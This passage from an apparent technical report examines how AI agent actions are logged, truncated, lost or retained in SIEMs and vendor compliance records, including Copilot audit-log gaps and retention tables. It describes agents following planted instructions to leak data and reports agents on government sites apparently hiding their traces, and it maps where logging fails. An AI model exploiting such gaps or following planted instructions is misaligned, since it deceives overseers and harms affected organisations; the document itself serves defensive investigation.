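| `user.email` | `user.email` | `clerk@example.com` |
| `tool_name` | `tool_name` | `Read` |
| `tool_input` | `tool_input` | The whole string, including the braces |

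The last row is a common difficulty with nested JSON. The value of `tool_input` is itself a piece of JSON, which Cowork has packed into a string. Splunk extracts the string but does not create a field for the file path inside it, so a search for `file_path="/contracts/terms.txt"` would miss the event. The analyst has to unpack the string with a second command, `spath`:

```
index=ai_agents sourcetype="claude:cowork" event.name=tool_result session.id="5f0c22"
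| dedup tool_use_id
| spath input=tool_input path=file_path output=file
| sort 0 event.sequence
| table _time event.sequence tool_name file success
```

The first line selects the completed tool calls in one session. The `dedup` command removes repeated copies of the same call, and `spath` puts the file path in a field called `file`. The query then sorts the results by Cowork's event counter, and the zero makes Splunk return every row. The output is a table with one row per tool call, in order.

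Variations on this search can leave out calls. An analyst who wants one row per session could gather the tool names with Splunk's `list` function, but it returns at most 100 values by default, so a session with 300 calls would show only 100 of them. Subsearches, which feed the results of one search into another, also return at most 100 results and run for at most 60 seconds by default. If 150 sessions opened a leaked file, a subsearch for those sessions could leave out 50.

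The sender can also put custom fields in a separate `fields` object instead of in `event`, according to *HEC*, a University of Illinois guide for the university's Splunk users. These fields then behave like metadata and do not appear in the event's text, so an analyst who searches only the text will miss them. Tealium's documentation for sending data to Splunk notes that the object must be a flat list, so a sender that uses it for an agent's nested arguments must first flatten them or pack them into a string.

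### What the default limits do to a long tool result

Cowork's events don't include the text of tool results, but Claude Code's traces and a company's own log of model calls can. Splunk has several limits that affect such records.

| Setting | Default | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| `TRUNCATE` | 10,000 bytes per line | Splunk discards the rest of the line before indexing it |
| `extraction_cutoff` | 5,000 bytes | Splunk stops extracting JSON fields automatically |
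| `maxchars` | 10,240 characters | Splunk stops looking for fields in the form `name=value` |
| `limit` | 100 fields | Splunk creates no more fields automatically during a search |
| `max_content_length` | About 800 MB per request | HEC does not accept the request |

Suppose an agent reads a long text file, and the log entry holds 60,000 bytes of the result on a single line of JSON, with about 1,000 bytes of identifiers before it and the success and duration fields after it. By default, Splunk keeps only the first 10,000 bytes of the line, which include about 9,000 bytes of the result, or 15%. Automatic JSON extraction covers only the first 5,000 bytes, which include less than 7% of the result. The success and duration fields are lost because they come after the cutoff.

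If an attacker has planted an instruction in that file, its position determines whether an analyst can find it.

| Position of the instruction in the log entry | In Splunk's stored text? | How an analyst could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Byte 3,000 | Yes | By searching the event's text, and perhaps the result field |
| Byte 7,000 | Yes | By searching the event's text |
| Byte 20,000 | No | Only in the original record, if it still exists |

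Even the first of these may not appear in a usable field. When a long value begins before the 5,000-byte cutoff and ends after it, Splunk can leave that field and all later ones empty. The 10,000-byte cut also removes the closing quotation mark and brace, so the remaining text is no longer valid JSON. In splunkreal's forum thread *How to configure Unviversal forwarder Props.conf for Truncate*, another user reports that their organisation removed the limit for JSON data for this reason.

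The 5,000-byte limit applies when someone searches, so an administrator can raise it after an incident and recover fields from events that Splunk already holds. The 10,000-byte limit applies when events arrive, so raising it later does not restore what was already cut off. A company that plans to log tool results therefore needs to change `TRUNCATE` before it starts. *Splunk*, a setup guide from the software-testing company Perfecto, tells customers to raise the 10,000-byte limit for events they send through HEC, so the change should also cover HEC if that advice is still current.

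Truncation can also cause missing timestamps. On Splunk's forum, wwhite12 describes JSON events with the timestamp at the end. Splunk read the timestamps correctly except when the events were very large, which truncation would explain, since it removes the end of the line. Putting the time, session and tool name at the start of the record makes them less likely to be lost.

Cowork caps the length of tool arguments, but the identifiers, folder paths and extra backslashes in the packed JSON could still bring an event above 5,000 bytes. The automatic extraction would then miss some fields.

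The optional "vectorized" JSON parser for HEC has a stricter limit, which Splunk documents as 8 MiB per event by default. If an event exceeds this limit, HEC ingests the events before it in the same request but drops the oversized event and every event after it. One huge tool result could therefore remove the records of the actions that followed. HEC returns an error, but the sender still has to resend the events without the oversized one.

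### Records that arrive late, twice or not at all

A pull collector delays records even when everything works. Sumo Logic's collector for OpenAI's records checks for new data once an hour by default, and customers can set the interval from five minutes to 24 hours. At the default setting, if an agent leaks a file one minute after a check, the record will not reach Sumo Logic for at least 59 minutes. That is too late to stop the leak, but the delay matters little to someone reconstructing the incident a month later.

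Expired credentials are more dangerous because the result looks like inactivity. If OpenAI rejects the key in the Splunk add-on, the agent index receives no new events. According to the add-on's documentation, administrators with missing events should check the key's permissions and then search Splunk's internal logs for errors. Those steps work once someone notices the problem, but an alert for an unusually long gap in events would catch it sooner.

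Section's *OpenAI Compliance API Connector* warns that OpenAI keeps compliance log files for only 30 days. If the key expires and nobody replaces it for 40 days, the first ten days of records will be gone when collection resumes. Splunk can also discard old records during recovery if administrators have set it to drop events older than a chosen age, a setting that is off by default. A company that has set this limit to seven days could retrieve a month of records from OpenAI and then lose most of them in its own SIEM.

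On the push route, whether events are lost depends on why delivery fails. If Splunk is unreachable or too busy, the OTel collector can queue events and retry, though a long enough outage will fill the queue. If the HEC token is invalid, the collector can treat the rejection as permanent and drop the data immediately, since resending the same request would not help. Ten minutes with an expired token may therefore lose every event sent in that time, even if the queue could have held them through an outage of the same length.

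Retries can also create duplicates. HEC offers acknowledgements, which let a sender check that Splunk has indexed its data. If an acknowledgement doesn't arrive, the sender can't tell whether the event or only the reply was lost, so it may send the event again. Splunk warns that one optional setting makes this more likely by deleting the oldest pending acknowledgements when a channel is more than 90% full. An investigator could then see two records of a payment that the agent made once. In Cowork's records, both copies would have the same `tool_use_id`, while two separate payments would have different ones. Without such an identifier, duplicates are much harder to distinguish from repeated actions.

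### Common schemas

A common schema gives equivalent fields from different products the same name, so that one search or detection rule works on all of them. Splunk's schema, the Common Information Model (CIM), groups events into models such as Authentication, Email and Change, and lists the standard fields for each. Splunk maps a product's fields to these names when someone runs a search, without altering the stored events. For example, an engineer can define an alias that makes Cowork's `user.email` also available as `user`.

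AWS, Splunk and other companies launched the vendor-neutral Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) in 2022. It defines classes of event, such as an API call or a sign-in, with standard attributes for each. Companies often convert records to OCSF before storing them, which simplifies later searches but makes a poor mapping harder to undo.

Agent events fit poorly into schemas designed for people and computers. CIM's Authentication and Change models have fields for a user and an action, but no standard field for a prompt or for an AI agent acting on someone's behalf. The Web model's `http_user_agent` field identifies browser software, not AI agents. If an engineer maps an employee's email address to `user` and doesn't record the agent in another field, rules that use CIM will attribute the agent's actions to the employee. OCSF allows extensions and has an `unmapped` object for fields that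 don't fit elsewhere. This preserves the data, but two companies may store the same agent detail in different places, so a shared detection rule will not find both.

Panther receives Cowork's OTel events without a separate OTel collector and converts them on arrival to its own schema for Claude's telemetry. The schema has dedicated fields for the prompt, the tool and the source of an approval. It also marks the packed content of `tool_input` as JSON, so Panther can parse the arguments without the extra step that Splunk needs.

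Panther connects these events to other logs by tagging fields. It tags Cowork's session and prompt identifiers as trace identifiers, and the user's email address as an email address. It also tags `user_id` as an actor identifier, although Panther describes that field as a random, anonymous machine identifier. An analyst who searches for an actor across several logs may therefore find a machine instead of a person. A purpose-built schema keeps more of the agent's details than CIM does, but analysts still have to check what each field means.

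### Why existing detection rules miss agents

A SIEM's detection rules are searches that run automatically and raise an alert when the results meet a condition. One rule might look for ten failed logins from the same address in five minutes, while another compares files with a list of known malware. An agent that follows a planted instruction triggers neither, because it already has a valid login and its harness is software the company installed. According to SC Media's guide to responding to agent incidents, standard rules react to volume, speed or known attack patterns, not to an agent exceeding its authority.

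The guide proposes an alert when an agent's credentials come from an unexpected place, when the agent uses a tool outside the list for its task, when its output is more than three standard deviations above its historical average, or when it makes more calls to other services than its delegated authority allows. These alerts are better suited to agents, but a single harmful action can still trigger none of them.

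Suppose an agent sends an average of 20 emails a day, with a standard deviation of four. The volume condition would raise an alert above 32 emails. If a planted instruction makes the agent email the customer list to an attacker on an otherwise average day, the total rises only to 21. The agent also uses its usual credentials, and one extra email is unlikely to exceed a limit on calls. Only the list of permitted tools could catch the leak, and only if the company had decided beforehand that this task did not require email.

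SC Media concedes that most organisations have no register detailed enough for this comparison. It suggests starting with a manual inventory of the agents that do the most consequential work, the tools they are allowed to use and the people responsible for them. It also advises companies to send agents' tool calls to their existing SIEM instead of buying a separate monitoring system, which it expects nobody would watch. That advice is sensible because the SIEM already holds the sign-in and laptop records an analyst would need for comparison.

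Splunk's published rules have only partly moved in this direction. In October 2025, Splunk released detections for Ollama, a program for running AI models on a company's own machines. They cover, among other things, scans of its interface, excessive requests, crashes, memory exhaustion and theft of the model. Most of these are attacks on the server that runs the model, and an agent misusing an approved connector would look quite different.

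At a Cisco conference in Amsterdam in 2026, Splunk, which Cisco owns, announced AI Agent Monitoring, which became available on 25 February. According to App Developer Magazine's *Splunk and cisco unveil a suite of innovations*, it measures the performance, quality, cost and security of applications that use language models and agents. It is part of Splunk Observability Cloud, which engineers use to keep software running. Security analysts typically work in Splunk Enterprise Security, so a company that buys the monitoring still has to make sure that the relevant events reach them.

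The same announcements included a way for AI systems to search Splunk's data through MCP, and a link to Cisco's Nexus One that lets customers analyse network telemetry where it is stored. Searching through MCP could speed up investigations, but if an attacker had planted instructions in a logged prompt, those instructions could enter the investigating agent's context. By August, Splunk (2026) was listing guidance from its threat researchers on multi-agent systems and on monitoring Claude through AWS's Bedrock service.

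Other vendors concentrate on behaviour over time. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam doubles AI detection coverage and adds Anthropic Claude support* (2026) reports that Exabeam, a security company, had raised its AI-related detections to 90. According to the article, agents often use approved applications and valid credentials, so risky activity can look legitimate until software analyses a longer period. That analysis requires a history of normal behaviour, which a newly deployed agent does not have. An agent that handles invoices one day and contracts the next may also lack a stable routine for comparison.

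## Actions that leave no record

Searches and detection rules can find only recorded actions. An agent's action may never be recorded because the logging software has a fault, the log doesn't cover the product, someone left a setting off, or the organisation doesn't know the agent exists. The reason determines where else an investigator can look. For example, Anthropic may still hold a transcript if nobody switched on Cowork's export to the SIEM, but Microsoft has no entry to hand over if Copilot never logged that it read a file.

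### Faults in the logging

When a user asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, Copilot should write a `CopilotInteraction` entry that names the file. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without recording that it had read the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he found the problem by accident while generating ordinary log entries to test a product. He then discovered that a user could deliberately cause the omission for any file.

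Korman reported the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center on the day he found it, 4 July. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, which would have placed it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers.

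The gap was also known before his report. heise's *AI assistant* notes that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix.

Companies that used Copilot during that time can't tell from the log which reads are missing. Korman argues that their logs are probably wrong, since he found the fault by accident. That is a good reason to think other customers lost entries too, but it doesn't show how many. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, describes no specific case of harm, but this is only weak reassurance because the flaw would also have hidden the evidence of a theft.

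Investigators could not count on the file store's log for a second copy either. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, SharePoint records a `FileAccessed` event. When Copilot reads the file for a user, the log by design shows a `CopilotInteraction` entry instead. Korman considers this correct, because the user did not open the file directly. But if that entry is missing, there may be no other record that names the file. A safer design would have the software that opens the file write the entry, so that neither the user's request nor the model's answer could affect it.

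Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a fault in the log of administrators' changes. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building custom agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, it failed to log four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as recorded:

- a change to an agent's authentication, which controls whether users have to sign in;
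- a change to its Application Insights settings, which control a detailed log that can include conversations;
- sharing the agent with other users;
- publishing a new version.

If someone with editing rights opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log, the administrative log would show neither change. The anonymous conversations would not produce `CopilotInteraction` entries either, because Copilot writes those only for signed-in users. An investigator might then find no record that the agent was exposed or that data leaked through it.

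Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Datadog confirmed that month that all four events were being logged, but on 13 November it reported that the authentication and Application Insights events were missing again. Microsoft said in December that another fix was due by 15 January 2026. On 16 January, one of the two events was appearing intermittently. Microsoft said on 2 March that it could not reproduce the problem, but both events were still being logged inconsistently when Datadog published its account on 10 March. Datadog had originally reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft replied that the omission was intended and changed the documentation to match.

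Datadog Security Labs suggests searching the affected weeks for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and general calls to its interface. These records show who used the product, which narrows the list of people to question, but they do not show what anyone changed.

Because one of the missing events concerned an agent's own logging, the case also shows why a platform should reliably record any change to its logging, including when someone turns a log off. Anthropic does this for its Compliance API, through which customers retrieve records of Claude use. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, turning the API off in the Claude Console, where developers manage their accounts, stops the recording of almost all activity, but Anthropic still records who turned it off and when. An investigator who finds a month with few records can therefore check whether someone had disabled the log.

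### Products outside the log

An audit log can work as designed and still omit an entire product. In late March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and said that companies needing audit trails should not enable Cowork for regulated work. Because Cowork was on by default, these companies had to notice the warning and turn it off.

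Coverage arrived in stages over the summer and autumn. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The transcripts are available only on the Enterprise plan.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the Compliance API |
|---|---|
| 3 August | Adds transcripts of Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone, in beta |
| 11 August | Adds transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines, in beta |
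| 26 August | Cowork and Claude Code transcripts leave beta; Claude Science and the Microsoft 365 add-ins join in beta |
| 18 September | Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, joins in beta |
| 24 September | Microsoft 365 add-ins leave beta |

These additions are of little help in investigating an incident from the spring. The API does not list sessions that ended before Anthropic began capturing sessions for that customer. Cowork kept its conversation history on users' computers, and administrators had no way to export it centrally. An investigator would need the employee's laptop, or the OTel events if the company had been collecting them.

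The beta described in Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* did not cover people who used Claude Code in a browser or through the Claude Platform, or sessions that went through another company's cloud service (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry). The beta has ended, but Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* still excludes Claude Code sessions that use a Claude Console API key, go through another company's cloud, or run in Claude Code's own cloud environment. A developer could therefore do the same work twice on the same laptop and leave a transcript only once, if they signed in differently each time.

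The API also omits sessions with zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep the customer's content. Customers with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law receive local transcripts only for Cowork and Claude Code.

Even when a session is covered, its transcript is incomplete. Anthropic builds local transcripts from the requests that reach its servers, so they omit anything that happened on the laptop and was not included in a request. They also omit the model's written reasoning, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the connector configuration. The API replaces PDFs and images with placeholders. In the invoice example, if Cowork passed the invoice to the model as a PDF, the transcript would show that the agent opened it but would not contain the planted sentence. If a tool extracted the text first, the sentence could appear in the tool's result.

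The API returns only the first 10,000 bytes of each text result by default, but a customer can request up to about 1 MiB. This truncation can be reversed while Anthropic still holds the transcript, unlike Splunk's truncation at ingestion.

Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists events for sign-ins, membership, chats, projects and files, but none specific to Cowork, so the name "audit logs" may mislead a company that expects them to cover agents. A search of these logs might show that an employee signed in on the day of an incident, but not that an agent then sent an email.

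### Settings left off

Some records are available only if the customer enabled them beforehand. Cowork sends no events through OTel until an administrator enters a collector's address. Even then, current versions leave content capture off unless the company also sets the `otlpContentCapture` policy on each device.

The policy is set per device, so the evidence can vary within one company. If the device-management software misses a laptop, events from that laptop will lack the prompts and tool inputs that other laptops send. According to Anthropic, some older versions of the desktop app do the opposite and send content when the policy is absent. A company that never set the policy could therefore have prompt text only from laptops running those versions.

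The policy also has no effect on sessions started on the web or in the mobile app, or on scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. These send only metadata. Cowork's collector settings do not apply to the Code tab of the same desktop app, so an employee can leave the monitored product by switching tabs.

Other platforms have similar defaults.

| Record | Default | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
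| Cowork events through OTel | Off | Enter a collector's address |
| Prompts, responses and tool inputs in those events | Off in current versions | Set the policy on each device |
| Anthropic's activity feed and local session transcripts | Off until a customer enables the Compliance API | Have the account's primary owner enable it |
| Model requests and responses on Amazon Bedrock | Off | Turn on invocation logging and choose where to store the logs |
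| Tool calls through an AgentCore gateway | Off | Create a CloudTrail trail and pay for the extra events |
| Administrators' changes in Copilot Studio | On | Nothing |

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running AI models. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that Bedrock can log the full text of requests and responses, but only after a customer turns on invocation logging. AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources* warns that a busy gateway can generate thousands of log entries in a short time, and advises customers to consider how long they leave logging on. A team that follows this advice to save money could have records of only part of an incident.

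Copilot Studio is the exception in the table, since Microsoft says it logs administrators' changes by default for every customer. The missing events in 2025 show that logging still needs to be checked even when it is on by default.

Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, recommends enabling the Compliance API before employees get access to Claude, because nobody can recover the missing records later. The lesson also allows a company with no process for reviewing the records to leave the API off, provided it writes down the condition for turning it on. That option deserves some caution, because an investigator may need the records months later even if nobody reads them day to day.

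### Agents the organisation does not know about

A company cannot configure logging for an agent it does not know its employees are using. An employee might install OpenClaw on a work laptop, or use Claude Code with a personal account. Anthropic captures local sessions for a company only while the user is signed in with the company's Enterprise account, so work done through a personal account will not appear in the company's transcripts.

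Some security products are marketed as able to find such agents, but what they can find depends on where they get their data. Anthropic lists dozens of products that use the Compliance API, and several build an inventory of a company's agents. An inventory drawn from that API alone can include only activity under the company's own account, so it may reveal an unexpected use of Claude but not an agent from another vendor. Software that monitors the laptop itself is more likely to find agents from other vendors.

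Network and identity logs can also help. A proxy log may show connections to a model provider from a computer that, according to company records, runs no agent. An identity log may show sign-ins to an agent-building product by people who have no obvious reason to use it. Datadog recommends searching for this kind of sign-in to Copilot Studio. Either log gives an investigator a machine or a person to start from, but probably not a list of what the agent did.

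Agents can also escape notice inside an approved product. Cowork lets an employee schedule a task that runs in Anthropic's cloud while the employee's laptop is closed. The Compliance API does not list a company's scheduled tasks. Each run appears as a separate session, without the task's name or schedule, so an investigator has to infer from several similar sessions that a task exists. Claude Code has its own scheduled jobs, called routines, and the API does not list them or provide transcripts of those that run in the cloud.

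Cowork's local sessions can also be hard to observe because they run code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's real one. A company's usual security software may detect little of what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a beta feature for macOS and Windows that lets administrators install their own security sensor in the virtual machine. The feature does not cover cloud sessions.

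### What an empty search result means

Suppose an analyst searches for records of an agent opening a customer file and finds none. The agent may not have opened the file, or one of the four causes above may have prevented the platform from recording it. The search may also have missed a record that exists.

If an analyst requests a particular local session through Anthropic's session interface and receives the error "404 Not Found", the session may never have existed. The interface returns the same error if the session belongs to an organisation that the analyst's key can't read, has zero data retention, or has passed its retention period.

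An analyst who filters cloud sessions by a user's ID misses the runs of that user's scheduled tasks, because the API treats an agent as the owner of those runs. In Claude Science, Anthropic's research app, the agent calls connectors from code it writes, so a search for a tool with the connector's name finds nothing even when the agent used the connector.

The API sometimes returns a message with no content and the reason `not_captured`. Anthropic cautions that a record may still have been stored, because the API returns the same reason when Anthropic's data-handling policies withhold the content. A company in a legal dispute would therefore be wrong to state from this label alone that no copy exists.

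A search in the first hour of an incident may also come back empty because the entries haven't appeared yet. Local transcripts typically appear within minutes, but Datadog allowed 24 hours for Microsoft's entries to appear.

How much an empty result should change an investigator's mind depends on how often the log misses the action in question. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the agent opened the file, and let *m* be the share of such reads that the log misses. If the log never invents entries, then after an empty result:

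*probability that the agent opened the file = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)*

Suppose the investigator starts with a 50% probability that a read occurred. If the log misses one read in ten, an empty search result lowers the probability to about 9%. If it misses half, the probability falls only to 33%. If the log does not cover the product, the probability stays at 50%.

This calculation assumes that the misses are unrelated to the person under investigation. The Copilot fault broke that assumption because a user could cause the omission. Even if the log had captured almost every ordinary read, it could have missed nearly every read by an insider who knew about the flaw. A high average capture rate would then have given investigators false confidence in the log when they were looking for such an insider.

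### Testing coverage with known actions

A company can estimate how much is missing from a log by performing actions and checking for their records. Datadog created a new agent in Copilot Studio, changed its authentication and Application Insights settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two kinds of event related to Copilot Studio, one for the agent's creation and one for general calls to the service. Datadog waited 24 hours for late entries, then identified the four missing event types by comparing its list of actions with Microsoft's list of documented events.

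The method works because the tester already knows what happened. In a real incident, an investigator has to infer the actions from the log, so a missing entry may go unnoticed. Counting the records does not help much because, according to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the API's lists come with no total count or checksum, and the volume of activity does not show whether an export is complete. The document recommends querying older periods again, because scheduled requests can miss an event that Anthropic indexes late.

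A company that uses Claude could test its logging by running a small task in each place where its employees work: Cowork on a laptop, Cowork on the web, a scheduled task in the cloud, and Claude Code under each kind of sign-in. Each task might open a harmless file with a unique name that the tester can search for later. Where the company collects only metadata, the tester would have to search by user and time instead. Checking both the vendor's records and the SIEM would show where an entry was lost. If the entry is in the vendor's records but not in the SIEM, the transfer probably failed.

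A single test can miss a logging failure that occurs only some of the time, as in Copilot Studio. If a platform logs an action half the time, one test has an even chance of finding nothing wrong, but five independent tests would all miss the problem only about 3% of the time. The November failure shows why a team should repeat its tests after the vendor announces a fix, and probably after major updates.

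Tests based on a vendor's documentation can miss unlogged actions because they tend to cover ordinary use. A tester who asked Copilot for one routine summary in early 2025 might well have found the correct entry and concluded that the log was reliable. Varying the requests improves the chance of finding a logging fault, but no set of tests can include every request an employee or attacker might make. A company also cannot test an agent it does not know it has.

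## How long records last and whether they can be trusted

Even if an agent's log is complete on the day of an incident, it can be gone before anyone asks for it. If the log survives, an investigator still has to know whether the agent, or someone who had hijacked it, could have changed the log.

### Retention periods at Anthropic and OpenAI

A retention period is the time a company keeps a record before deleting it. These periods vary widely, even within one vendor. The periods below come mostly from the November 2026 versions of Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's guide to data on its API. The period for Claude Code's local files comes from a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*.

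| Vendor | Record | Default period | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts and outputs sent through the API | At most 30 days | A zero-data-retention contract; up to two years for flagged content |
| Anthropic | Session transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers | Until the customer deletes them | The customer |
| Anthropic | Chats on the Enterprise plan | Until someone deletes them | A custom period of at least 30 days |
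| Anthropic | Compliance API transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines | Six years | A custom period; 30 days under the US health-privacy configuration |
| Anthropic | Compliance API transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud | No set limit | Deletion of the chat that started the session |
| Anthropic | Activity feed | Six years | The company's custom period does not affect it |
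| Anthropic | Claude Code's own transcript files on the user's machine | 30 days | A setting on the machine |
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs for the API | Up to 30 days | A zero-data-retention contract removes customer content; legal duties can extend the period |
| OpenAI | Responses stored by the Responses API | 30 days | Turning storage off |
| OpenAI | Stored agents and conversations in the API | Until the customer deletes them | The customer |
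| OpenAI | Compliance Logs Platform | 30 days | Nothing, but customers can download the files |

The first row combines two slightly different statements. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Newer Anthropic documentation says that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain recent models that require 30 days of retention. For other models, Anthropic may not have a copy for investigators even the next day.

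How long a record remains available can also depend on how the customer retrieves it. Anthropic says its audit-log export covers only the past 180 days, although the activity feed keeps events for six years where a company has enabled it.

Custom periods apply to the whole organisation. If the payments team needs a 30-day limit on chats, every other team gets the same limit. Anthropic warns that shortening the period also erases existing history, and that the Compliance API cannot return the erased chats, files or local transcripts. However, Anthropic excludes Managed Agents and features that run Claude Code in the cloud from custom periods, so a company with a 30-day policy may still have agent transcripts from last year. Similarly, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately, so a report that an agent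 wrote may remain after the conversation is deleted.

OpenAI advises customers who need compliance logs for more than 30 days to download them continuously, because it cannot recover deleted data. The customer then decides how long to keep the copies, and some companies discard them early to save money.

### Zero data retention

Some companies protect confidential or personal data by asking for zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the vendor keeps no prompts or outputs after returning a response. If an agent leaks a file, the vendor usually has no transcript to hand over, and the customer's own logs may be the only full record of what the model received.

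Vendors can keep some data even under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI reserves the right to retain flagged content from particular customers and models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A vendor may therefore be more likely to have a record of an agent scanning another company's network than of one emailing a customer list to the wrong address.

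Zero data retention (ZDR) also covers only some features. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, code-execution container data for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It does not block these features for ZDR customers, so a developer who uses one creates data that ZDR does not cover. OpenAI's stored agents and conversations are also ineligible for ZDR. An investigator therefore needs to know which features the agent used as well as which contract the company signed.

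Retention also depends on the model. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors up to version 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that a new safeguards system would eventually give customers the protections of zero data retention (ZDR) on these models. Anthropic's November documentation still lists the requirement, including for version 5.1.

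A customer with zero data retention can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace to use these models there, while its other workspaces retain nothing. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic tells such customers to create a separate Azure subscription. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment, so an investigator would need to request it from that provider, not Anthropic.

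### How long incidents take to notice

The agency in the Australian case heard about the agent's access after 84 days. If an ordinary company's agent also reached private files on 18 June and the company took as long to find out, it wouldn't know until 10 September. Which logs it still had by then would depend on how long they were retained.

| Record kept for | Example | Gone after | Available on 10 September? |
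|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | OpenClaw's runtime log | 19 June | No |
| 30 days | OpenAI's compliance logs; Claude Code's local files | 18 July | No |
| 180 days | Anthropic's audit-log export | 15 December | Yes |
| Six years | Anthropic's activity feed | June 2032 | Yes |

A 30-day record would have expired almost eight weeks before anyone knew to look for it. Even 180 days can be too short for an incident that develops slowly. The forensics company Asymmetric Security examined activity from March to September 2026 by OpenAI's agents on the websites of the Australian government and other public bodies. An event on 1 March would have dropped out of a 180-day export on 28 August, before the activity ended.

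Some of the evidence in that investigation was on services that neither OpenAI nor the affected organisations controlled. Digi24's *Raport alarmant* reports that the agents created temporary email accounts that disappeared after 48 hours. It also reports that Asymmetric could not rule out access to sensitive data. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the agents used private accounts on Urlquery, a service that scans websites for malware, while collecting data from 55 sites. Asymmetric could not establish whether the agents were trying to hide their activity or working around a test's constraints.

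Researchers who found about 18,000 posts by apparent OpenAI agents on public wikis also depended on other people's retention rules. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* notes that one wiki saved every edit longer than 64 characters and another saved only those longer than 100. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history but could not recover a few of them.

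These cases are too few and too unusual to establish a typical delay. A company will probably notice within minutes if an agent deletes its main database, but a quiet data leak is more likely to go unnoticed until after the logs have been deleted.

In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (July 2026), Brandy Wityak, a vice-president at the security company LevelBlue, says which records disappear first after incidents involving "shadow AI". The term means AI tools that employees use without their company's approval. She names firewall logs of outbound connections to AI platforms such as claude.ai and api.openai.com, which are often gone before her team arrives. Wityak says these logs are often the clearest evidence of what data left and when, although they seldom show the content.

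Evidence in a computer's memory is even more urgent to collect, because anything the user does afterwards may overwrite it. Wityak's team therefore asks the company to secure the user's device first and to stop any relevant logs from expiring. Companies have sometimes taken three days to reply that they could not find the logs or had never stored them. A log kept for 30 days can expire during that search if the incident is already four weeks old.

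Securing a laptop does little, however, if the agent runs elsewhere. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) describes personal agents such as Claude Duet, which run in the provider's cloud and connect to an employee's email, calendar and other accounts. An employee may connect the same agent to work and personal accounts. The employer can preserve the records on its own mail server, but it may have no right to retrieve the agent's history from the employee's private account.

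### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

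These rules do not apply yet. Pustozerova and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. They give 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. On that timetable, providers will have to report serious incidents for more than a year before the logging requirements apply.

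The articles also leave out much of what an investigator needs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation between agents. Six months of retention may also be too short. If an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in August, the company could already have lawfully deleted the January record. An agent that checks invoices may not count as high-risk, in which case the articles would not require any log.

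*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating groups of agents, criticises such duties for assuming that each operator controls its own logs. When agents from several organisations work together, no single organisation holds the whole record. Each could keep its share for six months and still be unable to establish where a harmful instruction came from.

Technical standards might fill in some of the missing fields. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. The proposal cites the AI Act's logging requirements, but it is only an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. It expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

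### Duties to delete and orders to preserve

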